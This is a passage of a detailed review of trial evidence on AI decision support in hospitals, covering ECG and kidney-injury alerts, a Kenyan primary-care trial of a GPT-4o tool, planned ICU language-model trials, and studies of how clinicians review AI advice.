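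It is less clear how the warnings worked. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and Topol writes that a warning typically led to an ICU transfer and greater awareness of the risk. Cardiac deaths in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which explains only about 2 points of the 7-point fall in deaths. The rest must have come from fewer deaths of other causes, although the AI only analysed a heart tracing. Doctors may simply have watched the flagged patients more closely.

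According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, all the patients had come in through emergency or internal medicine departments, and the trial randomised individual patients rather than doctors, so the same physicians treated both groups. If the warnings led physicians to watch all their patients more closely, including those in the comparison group, the trial would have underestimated the effect. This spillover is called contamination. Lin and several colleagues could profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

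A similar alert had no such effect in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial in hospital inpatients. The AI used the ECG to look for a weakly pumping heart. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients when they had the AI's help and 17.3% when they didn't. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the AI group and 4.5% in the other group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

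### Kidney alerts and the extra deaths

In the 2010s and early 2020s, many hospitals introduced alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The condition is common and dangerous, and doctors often overlook it because it has no symptoms of its own. A computer can easily detect it from blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested such an alert on 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Of these patients, 32% were in an ICU. A pop-up appeared each time a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant opened the patient's chart. They could agree or disagree with the diagnosis, add it to the patient's problem list and order tests from a menu. Agreeing or disagreeing silenced the alert for that clinician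 for 48 hours. A typical patient's alerts went to seven clinicians.

The alerts changed care slightly. Staff recorded the kidney injury in 70% of cases with alerts and 63% without, and more patients with alerts received fluid through a vein within a day (38.4% against 34.8%). But the main outcome, which was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% without.

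The result differed sharply between non-teaching and teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). The relative risk was 1.82 (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), or about one extra death for every 14 patients with alerts. At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89, a difference that could be due to chance.

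The doubts about the San Francisco trial apply here too, because the finding rests on 92 deaths and Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. However, they had already planned to compare hospitals, and chance would not often produce such a strong contrast between the two groups.

The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. Too much fluid is an obvious possible cause, since it can flood the lungs, but the changes in care they measured did not appear to account for the difference. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson wonders whether staff gave too much fluid or became distracted, and says there is no "one clear culprit". Teaching hospitals have more junior doctors and specialists on site who might catch a poor response to an alert, but this explanation is speculative,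 and two hospitals are too few to test it.

Other studies of kidney alerts have mostly found no effect on deaths. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier trial of 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania, in which alerts changed neither care nor outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less worsening of the kidney injury, but not with fewer deaths.

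A study's design seems to strongly affect whether it finds a benefit. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials had less favourable results. A hospital that compares its results before and after installing an alert may therefore see a benefit that a randomised trial would not confirm.

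### Why better care may not mean fewer deaths

Munoz and colleagues found that eight trials improved a process measure and two reduced deaths. This gap exists partly because a small change in care may reduce deaths by too little for a trial to detect. In the kidney trial, about 4 more patients in every 100 received fluid. If the fluid saved one in 20 of those extra patients, which is a generous assumption, deaths would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, and a trial of 6,030 patients would almost certainly miss that. So a trial that finds no reduction in deaths may have missed a small but worthwhile one.

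A process measure can also improve without helping patients. Wilson and colleagues note that acute kidney injury has no proven treatment. Writing the diagnosis in the record doesn't treat it, and extra fluid helps some patients and harms others. Antibiotics work against bacterial infections, but giving them sooner did not measurably reduce deaths in the one-hour sepsis trial described earlier.

Process measures are most useful for finding out where advice failed. If an alert leaves care unchanged, as in the trial of the weak-heart alert, staff may have ignored it or had nothing useful to add. If care changes but deaths don't, the treatment may be ineffective or the trial too small to detect a difference.

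### What the systems asked staff to do

The table compares the four main systems. The death rates cover different periods and kinds of patient, so they can be compared only within a row.

| System | How staff received the message | What it called for | Deaths with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Coloured icon on the patient list, visible to the whole team | Attention to a patient at rising risk | 0.55% and 0.95% (as first event only) |
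| San Francisco sepsis algorithm | Phone call to the nurse in charge | A bedside check under the hospital's sepsis routine | 9.0% and 21.3% |
| ECG mortality alert | Report and warning to the patient's physician | Attention to a patient at high risk of death | 3.6% and 4.3% |
| Kidney alert | Pop-up on opening the chart, for everyone who could place orders | A yes or no to the diagnosis, with optional tests | 15.6% and 8.6% at two non-teaching hospitals; no clear change at four teaching hospitals |

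Interruption probably matters, but these trials don't establish that pop-ups fail and quieter messages work. The kidney trial generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient, including the hidden ones in the usual-care group. But the San Francisco trial used phone calls, which also interrupt, and it reported the largest benefit of all.

A better explanation may be that staff had something useful to do in response. In San Francisco, the nurse followed an established routine that could lead to antibiotics. A doctor who received an ECG warning could move the patient to a unit with closer monitoring. The kidney alert, however, flagged a problem with no proven remedy, and its designers deliberately excluded riskier treatments, such as fluid, from its options. But the four systems differ in too many ways to show which feature made the difference.

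CONCERN and the ECG alert both led to more intensive care, which may be how they saved lives. A warning adds less for patients already in the ICU, who have a nurse close by and continuous monitoring. To save lives there, it would have to prompt better treatment, not just closer attention. The benefit on the wards also depends on free ICU beds. *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation* suggests that hospitals should increase their ICU capacity before adopting a system like CONCERN.

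### From alerts to language models

Unlike the kidney alert, a language model could read the notes, work out whether a patient's kidneys were failing from dehydration or from a drug, and recommend fluid in the first case or stopping the drug in the second. Such advice might well do more good than an alert when the team has overlooked an effective treatment. None of the alert trials tested this, so their results can't be used to set a lower or upper limit on what language models could achieve.

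A false alert mainly wastes staff time, while a wrong recommendation can lead directly to the wrong drug or dose. But the kidney trial suggests that false alerts should be taken seriously too. Its ethics boards judged the alert to carry minimal risk and waived the need for patients' consent, yet deaths were higher with the alerts at two of the six hospitals. An average across all six would have hidden this, so a trial of a language model should report deaths for each hospital separately.

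Language models also change faster than trials can run. The CONCERN team planned to update their model every three months, but after an interim check they kept one version throughout, so their result applies to that version. Munoz and colleagues found that trial reports often lacked full details of which version was used or how clinicians interacted with it. A two-year trial of a commercial language model would probably outlast several versions of it. The researchers would have to freeze one version and risk testing an outdated product, or allow updates and get a result for a mixture of versions.

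## What happened when clinicians used language models with real patients?

The best evidence comes from primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there wrote better notes and treatment plans when they had a language model, but their patients did not clearly do better. In intensive care, no completed trial of a language model appears to have reported patient outcomes by early December 2026. Researchers in Massachusetts have registered an intensive care trial, but the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting in May 2026.

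### The AI Consult trial

AI Consult is a tool inside the record system of Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As the officer fills in the record, the tool sends the entries, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and then shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a critical concern. The officer can read the advice, copy parts of it into the record or ignore it.

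In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with it and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learned from the tool with one patient could affect how they treated the next. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

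The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each reported event. Neither the callers nor the reviewers knew which group the patient was in.

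Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than in the comparison group (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But the main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, means the odds of treatment failure were lower in the AI group after adjustment.

### How the crude and adjusted results can disagree

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with the tool divided by the odds without it. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk. The crude odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08, or 8% higher odds with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio means 23% lower odds with the tool.

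The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups came from different clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the comparison group and only 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088, and Kawangware had 24 and 329. With about six officers per clinic, one or two busy officers can easily shift a clinic's numbers toward one group. If the clinics that supplied most of the AI group also had sicker patients, the tool would look worse in the crude comparison than it really was.

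An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the bottom row because most of its patients came from Clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

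Agweyu and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that gives each clinic and each officer their own baseline failure rate and estimates how much the tool changes the odds of failure relative to those baselines. The officer baselines also keep one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result. When the researchers also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience, the odds ratio fell slightly further, to 0.72.

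The adjusted result is the better guide, and it was the main analysis, not one added later to save the result. But adjustment changed the estimate from 8% higher odds to 23% lower, which is uncomfortable in a randomised trial because the answer depends heavily on the adjustment. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would have kept the groups more even and left less to adjust for.

### What the interval leaves possible

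The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds, including no effect. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit or a large harm is unlikely, but a modest benefit is quite possible.

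The trial was never likely to detect a modest benefit. The researchers chose its size to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice that officers are free to ignore. (They write that failures were rarer than anticipated, but the 2.0% in the comparison group is exactly what they had planned for.)

A modest benefit could still be worthwhile because the language model cost about 4 US cents per patient. If it did prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees would be about $8 per failure prevented, though software, training and support would add to that.

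The point estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Missing patients are also a small concern, since the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. The difference of 32 is tiny compared with 9,691 patients but not compared with 196 failures, and it would matter if many of the missing patients were unreachable because they were in hospital.

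Other factors could have hidden a benefit. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, so the tool may have had fewer mistakes to catch than it would elsewhere.

Fourteen days is also a short time in which to detect harm from a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed, and says she would have missed it on any other day. This happened well after the trial, but if she had missed such a defect during the trial and sent the child home, it might not have been discovered by the second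 phone call, in which case the visit would have counted as a success.

The trial offers almost no information about deaths because only six patients died. In the AI group, 14 patients were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the comparison group, and the interval around that difference runs from 70% lower odds to nearly double the odds. Simulations for the research team suggested that detecting a modest change in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

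OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Better notes and half-followed advice

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, an earlier study of almost the same tool covered nearly 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

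Both findings depend on what the officer wrote down. Officers could copy the tool's wording into the record, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's writing and not from a change in the patient's care. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific treatments they examined. Officers gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it. With the tool, they started treatment for 17% of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, compared with 24% without it. These groups were small, so neither difference is strong evidence, but neither clearly reflects the better treatment plans that the panel saw in the records. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the model's fees.

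The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases (4.2%) and neutral in the remaining 40.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

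Officers rejected the advice outright 232 times, so they must have followed some or all of it in at least 484 of those 716 decisions. The more common problem seems to have been that officers took one part of a good suggestion and left the rest. They may have been busy or unconvinced, or they may have known something about the patient that wasn't in the record, in which case the panel's verdict is too harsh.

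Partial use of this kind could by itself produce a result like the trial's. Suppose the advice prevents 40% of treatment failures when officers follow it fully, 20% when they follow it partly and none when they ignore it. If officers responded to all its advice as they did to the red alerts, failures would fall by 0.195 × 40% + 0.573 × 20%, or about 19%. This trial would probably have missed a reduction of that size, even though following the advice fully would prevent 40% of failures.

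The review of red alerts covers only cases in which the tool flagged a concern, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green signal to a patient who was in danger.

### From a clinic to an intensive care unit

The invented patient with septic shock could not have taken part in the Kenyan trial, because Agweyu and colleagues excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or emergency referral. At 58, she would also have been unusually old for the trial, since only 136 of the 9,347 patients analysed (1.5%) were over 55.

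A language model may help less in an ICU than it helps a clinical officer, who often works alone. ICU staff already watch their patients closely, so the software, like alerts, has less to add.

Other differences suggest the opposite. An ICU team makes far more decisions about each patient, with more data than anyone can read, so it has more chances to miss something. Each mistake also matters more. Six people died among the thousands in the Kenyan trial, while more than a quarter of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Even a small proportional improvement in an ICU could therefore save a noticeable number of lives.

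Bad advice would also be more dangerous in intensive care, because a wrong vasopressor dose can do harm within minutes, whereas an unsuitable tablet prescribed in a clinic can often be corrected at the next visit. If a 20-bed unit received one suggestion per patient per day and 4.2% of them were unsafe, as with the red alerts in Kenya, staff would have to catch nearly one unsafe suggestion a day on average.

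A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, though that would not help much if clinicians went on using only part of it.

### The planned ICU trial

A research group at MetroWest Medical Center in Massachusetts leads POC-AI-ICU, the trial that comes closest to filling the gap. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* describes a plan to enrol about 1,000 adults in medical ICUs, at first in two community hospitals. The researchers will randomize whether each patient's doctors receive advice from ChatGPT-5.

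Researchers will consult the model once, at admission, giving it de-identified data from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports. It will return a main diagnosis, up to five ranked alternatives, further information to look for and a prioritised list of treatments. The admitting doctors will review this advice, use whatever they choose and fill in a short questionnaire about whether it changed their plans.

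The model will also produce advice for patients in the comparison group, but their doctors won't see it. Researchers could check how many errors in that group the hidden advice would have warned about, and how many errors of the same kind still happened when doctors could see the advice. That would help to separate bad advice from good advice that doctors didn't use.

The primary outcome is a composite of medical errors during the first seven days in the ICU, or until the patient leaves the ICU, if sooner. Secondary outcomes include 90-day mortality, length of stay and days free of a ventilator. With 1,000 patients, the trial could be too small to detect a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

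Reviewers who don't know which group a patient was in will look for errors in the chart. In Kenya, the language model improved the charts. If the same happens in Massachusetts, reviewers might record fewer errors in the AI group even if the care was the same, because decisions may look more reasonable when doctors explain them more fully.

A single round of advice at admission also leaves out most of ICU care. For the invented patient, ChatGPT-5 might point out that her antibiotic doesn't cover a likely cause of her pneumonia, which could save her life. But it would give no advice that night about whether to add vasopressin, or three days later about whether she still needs the ventilator. The trial also excludes patients whose key test results are missing at admission. Some of them will have deteriorated too fast for the laboratory to finish the tests, and their doctors might have especially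 wanted a second opinion.

The registry record, *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, gives a start date of 31 December 2025 but still listed the trial as not yet recruiting on 19 May 2026. The sponsor had last updated the record in December 2025, so recruitment may have begun without the record showing it. The main results are planned to be complete in December 2028, when ChatGPT-5 will be about three years old.

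### Smaller ICU studies

Tundra Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians* describes a randomised pilot at Seoul National University Hospital that ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Fifteen ICU physicians worked some periods with ChatGPT and others with only their usual resources, such as colleagues, guidelines and textbooks. They then answered questionnaires about workload, confidence and how useful they found the help. The answers can show whether ICU doctors are willing to use a language model, which is useful to know before a larger trial, but not whether their patients benefit.

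Mayo Clinic's study of a *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Framework* concerns summaries that a language model writes from live patient data for clinicians on hospital wards and in Mayo's eICU, which monitors ICU patients remotely. The researchers want to know whether the summaries are accurate, useful and easy to work with, so the study is less directly about bedside care than its title suggests. They had listed no publications.

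In *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026) followed patients in a Turkish ICU during their stay and asked ChatGPT and Gemini whether each was ready to leave. The doctors did not see the answers, so the models could not affect anyone's care. As in most of the replay tests, the researchers treated the doctors' decisions as the correct answers. They found that ChatGPT matched those decisions more often than Gemini did.

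Two other studies involve ICU patients and language models but not decisions about treatment in the unit. Decentrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Written Communication for Families of Intensive Care Unit Patients* lists a completed study of daily written summaries for relatives. *Application of Large Language Models Techniques to Post-ICU Syndrome Management* is a Chinese trial of a recovery programme, with a target of 90 participants. Elsewhere in hospital medicine, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found only one trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid, and its 50 physicians worked on written cases. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it.

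Doctors are already using generative AI without waiting for the trials. *The "DeepSeek effect" and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* reports two online surveys of critical care physicians at Chinese teaching hospitals, one before DeepSeek released its model in January 2025 and one after. The share who used generative AI rose from 65% to 94%. The respondents were volunteers, and some may use AI only for tasks such as drafting lectures, so the share who consult it about patients may be much lower. But if doctors in a trial's comparison group ask a language model about difficult cases on their own phones, the trial no longer compares care with and without one. To avoid this, the Seoul pilot barred physicians from using generative AI for clinical decisions during the comparison periods. Such a ban is manageable with 15 willing physicians, but much harder to enforce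 for three years in busy community hospitals.

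## Does a clinician's review make AI suggestions safer?

A clinician's review makes AI suggestions safer only if the clinician can tell good suggestions from bad ones. In experiments, doctors stopped most glaring errors but missed many subtler ones, and they rejected a lot of good advice. Doctors with AI usually did better than doctors without it, but seldom better than the AI alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations, so it is only a rough guide to what happens at the bedside.

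### Two ways for a review to fail

Suppose that on the invented patient's second night in the ICU, her blood pressure is still low and an AI suggests another litre of fluid. Her lungs are already filling with fluid, which the doctor can hear through a stethoscope. He orders the litre anyway because the suggestion looks reasonable and cites a guideline, which is an example of automation bias. The next morning, the AI correctly warns that her antibiotic doesn't work against the bacterium the laboratory has just identified, but the doctor has dismissed six poor suggestions since breakfast and dismisses this warning too.

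For decisions with one right answer, a short formula combines the two errors:

Correct decisions with AI = correct decisions alone + (AI right, clinician wrong) × share accepted − (AI wrong, clinician right) × share accepted

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, a clinician working alone would be right 850 times and an AI working alone 900 times. Accepting the AI's advice corrects a mistake in the 100 decisions where only the AI is right, and creates one in the 50 where only the clinician is right. In the remaining 850, both are right or both are wrong, so accepting the advice doesn't change whether the decision is right.

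| What the clinician accepts | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| 80% of useful corrections, 10% of harmful ones | 80 | 5 | 925 |
| 30% of both | 30 | 15 | 865 |
| Everything | 100 | 50 | 900 |

The selective clinician in the second row beats the AI. The one in the third row does slightly better than when working alone, but would have done better still by copying all of the AI's answers. A clinician who accepts the same share of good and bad advice can never beat this AI, because the result is always 850 plus 50 times that share. A reviewer beats the AI only by rejecting more harmful suggestions than useful ones. The selective clinician rejects 45 harmful suggestions and 20 useful ones.

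### How well doctors tell good advice from bad

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the quantities in this formula. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that cites passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own. Of their 736 answers, 521 (70.8%) were correct before they saw CORA's and 608 (82.6%) were correct afterwards.

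In 171 cases CORA was right and the physician wrong, and the physicians accepted the correction in 110 of them (64%). In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA wrong, and the physicians gave up their right answer in 17 (35%). The formula gives 521 + 110 − 17 = 614. The actual total was 608, apparently because physicians also dropped six right answers that CORA had agreed with.

If they had copied CORA's answers, they would have got 644 right. They rejected 31 harmful suggestions, but also 61 useful ones. Even the improvement over working alone may come partly from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

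The test closest to real intensive care took place in a simulated unit in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues had 38 ICU doctors prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis. Each doctor chose doses, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor, and also asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

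The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, only two doctors gave in, both junior.

These doctors clearly could tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones, but the effect of their review depends on how common unsafe ones are. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 50 in every 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 42 of those 50, but also about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose may do no harm, since the doctor's own dose may be just as good. But if the AI's safe doses were better than the doctors' own, more than a quarter of the patients who could have benefited would miss out.

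Doctors did much worse in two studies with less obvious errors. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of reading GPT-4o's diagnoses. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers inserted errors into the advice that half of the physicians received on three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other physicians' after adjustment (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

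According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough protection against wrong advice, but it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none, because both groups could get advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an even larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms after seeing a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

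The London result probably differs because the errors were easier to see. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and they acknowledge that this may have made doctors look better at catching errors than they are. A slightly wrong mammogram rating is much harder to notice. An ICU doctor would therefore probably notice a tenfold overdose but could easily miss a plausible antibiotic that is wrong for the patient.

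### When doctors take part of the advice

In the formula, a clinician either accepts or rejects advice whole, which is often too simple for ICU treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud while choosing fluid and vasopressor treatment for four recorded sepsis patients. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw recommendations from the AI Clinician, a treatment recommender trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what doctors had usually done.

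Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted or rejected each suggestion as a whole, and two accepted at least part of the advice every time. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. For example, one agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but decided to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial also tended to follow only part of the advice. A plan that mixes the AI's advice with the clinician's own judgment may be sensible, but the AI has not evaluated it, and its effect could differ from that of either original plan.

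When clinicians saw the AI's advice, the share of their decisions that matched it rose from 33% to about 42%, while full agreement with senior doctors' usual choice fell from 63% to 50%. The advice seems to have led some clinicians away from the standard treatment without leading them to choose the AI's. But each version of the test included only 24 decisions, so chance could explain both changes.

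A larger experiment found a clearer effect on doses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 ICU doctors prescribe for 16 patients each on a computer. Seeing the AI's doses changed the fluid prescription by an average of 90 mL per hour, compared with prescriptions for the same patients without advice. Over a full day, that would be about 2.2 litres, slightly more than the invented patient should receive in her first three hours. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the advice improved treatment.

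### Do explanations help?

An AI could explain its advice so that the doctor can check the reasoning, but most experiments have found little benefit from this. Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors which measurements had most influenced the recommended dose. Those doctors changed the fluid dose by an average of 85 mL per hour, compared with 90 without the explanation. Doctors who said the explanations were useful followed the advice no more closely than the others. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, a similar explanation raised ratings of the AI's usefulness by almost a point on a seven-point scale, but clinicians agreed with its advice no more often.

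Following advice more often only helps if the advice is good, so the London simulation is a better test. Some of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe, so they evidently noticed something was wrong. But they looked at the explanations no more often than when the advice was safe, and they didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate.

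*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields and found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The experiments predate mid-2023, so few can have involved modern language models, which can write fluent explanations.

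Fluent explanations make wrong advice more convincing, at least to laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Digital Health Insights reports that the explanations did not significantly raise physicians' accuracy but had a modest benefit, because physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

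Citations let a doctor read the source, which should make them more useful. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians accepted more of CORA's corrections, both useful and harmful, when they thought at least one cited passage supported its answer. They then accepted 77% of useful corrections and 65% of harmful ones, compared with 34% and 8% when they thought no passage did. The gap between useful and harmful corrections was therefore smaller when they believed the citations, at 12 percentage points rather than 26.

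The 65% represents only 15 of 23 decisions, and it doesn't prove that the citations misled anyone. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously. Still, a passage about the right disease and drug can seem to support an answer without containing the fact that settles the question.

A warning about the particular case may work better than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval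 1.4 to 13.9).

Three other language models produced the ratings, so they had in effect checked ChatGPT's work before these physicians read it. The check probably worked unusually well because the researchers had planted the errors. Another model has a good chance of spotting a planted error, but it may be less likely to spot a mistake it would have made itself.

### Time, fatigue and loss of skill

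Reviewers in these experiments had far more time than most ICU staff have. The London doctors were under no time pressure and had about seven minutes per patient, and the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases. In a 20-bed unit with one suggestion per patient per hour, staff would receive 480 suggestions a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 16 hours. At one suggestion per patient per day, close to ICUGuardian's alert rate in its replay test, the reviews would take 40 minutes.

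A rushed clinician is likely to check less and rely on habit. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A clinician can check a dose against a patient's weight in seconds, but may have to read three days of notes and culture results to check whether an antibiotic suits the infection. Automation bias may therefore be worst for the suggestions that most need careful checking.

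Alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false ones, makes clinicians accept less advice, whereas deference makes them accept more. At ICUGuardian's precision of about 22%, a nurse who dismisses every alert will be right almost four times out of five, so the habit will feel justified. Most of these experiments took each participant about an hour or less, which is too short to show how clinicians' reviewing changes after months of mediocre alerts. In the formula, fatigue and deference do the same damage, because both bring the shares of good and bad advice that a clinician accepts closer together.

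Relying on AI for years could also make clinicians worse at the task. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) notes that researchers have already documented this decline among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Finding growths on video is a narrow visual skill, so the result may not apply to managing septic shock.

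If clinicians lost skill, their review of AI suggestions would get worse too. Suppose the clinician in the invented example slips from 850 correct decisions in 1,000 to 800, so that the AI now suggests 140 useful corrections and 40 harmful ones. A clinician as selective as before would accept 112 of the useful corrections and 4 of the harmful ones, making 800 + 112 − 4 = 908 correct decisions, compared with 925 before the slip. In practice, a less skilled clinician would probably become less selective too. When the software is down, the clinician would make 800 correct decisions in 1,000 instead of 850.

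### Should the doctor decide first?

One way to protect clinicians' judgement is to have them write a plan before they see the AI's advice. This keeps them in practice and gives the hospital a record of what the clinician and the AI each thought. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis of each written case before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

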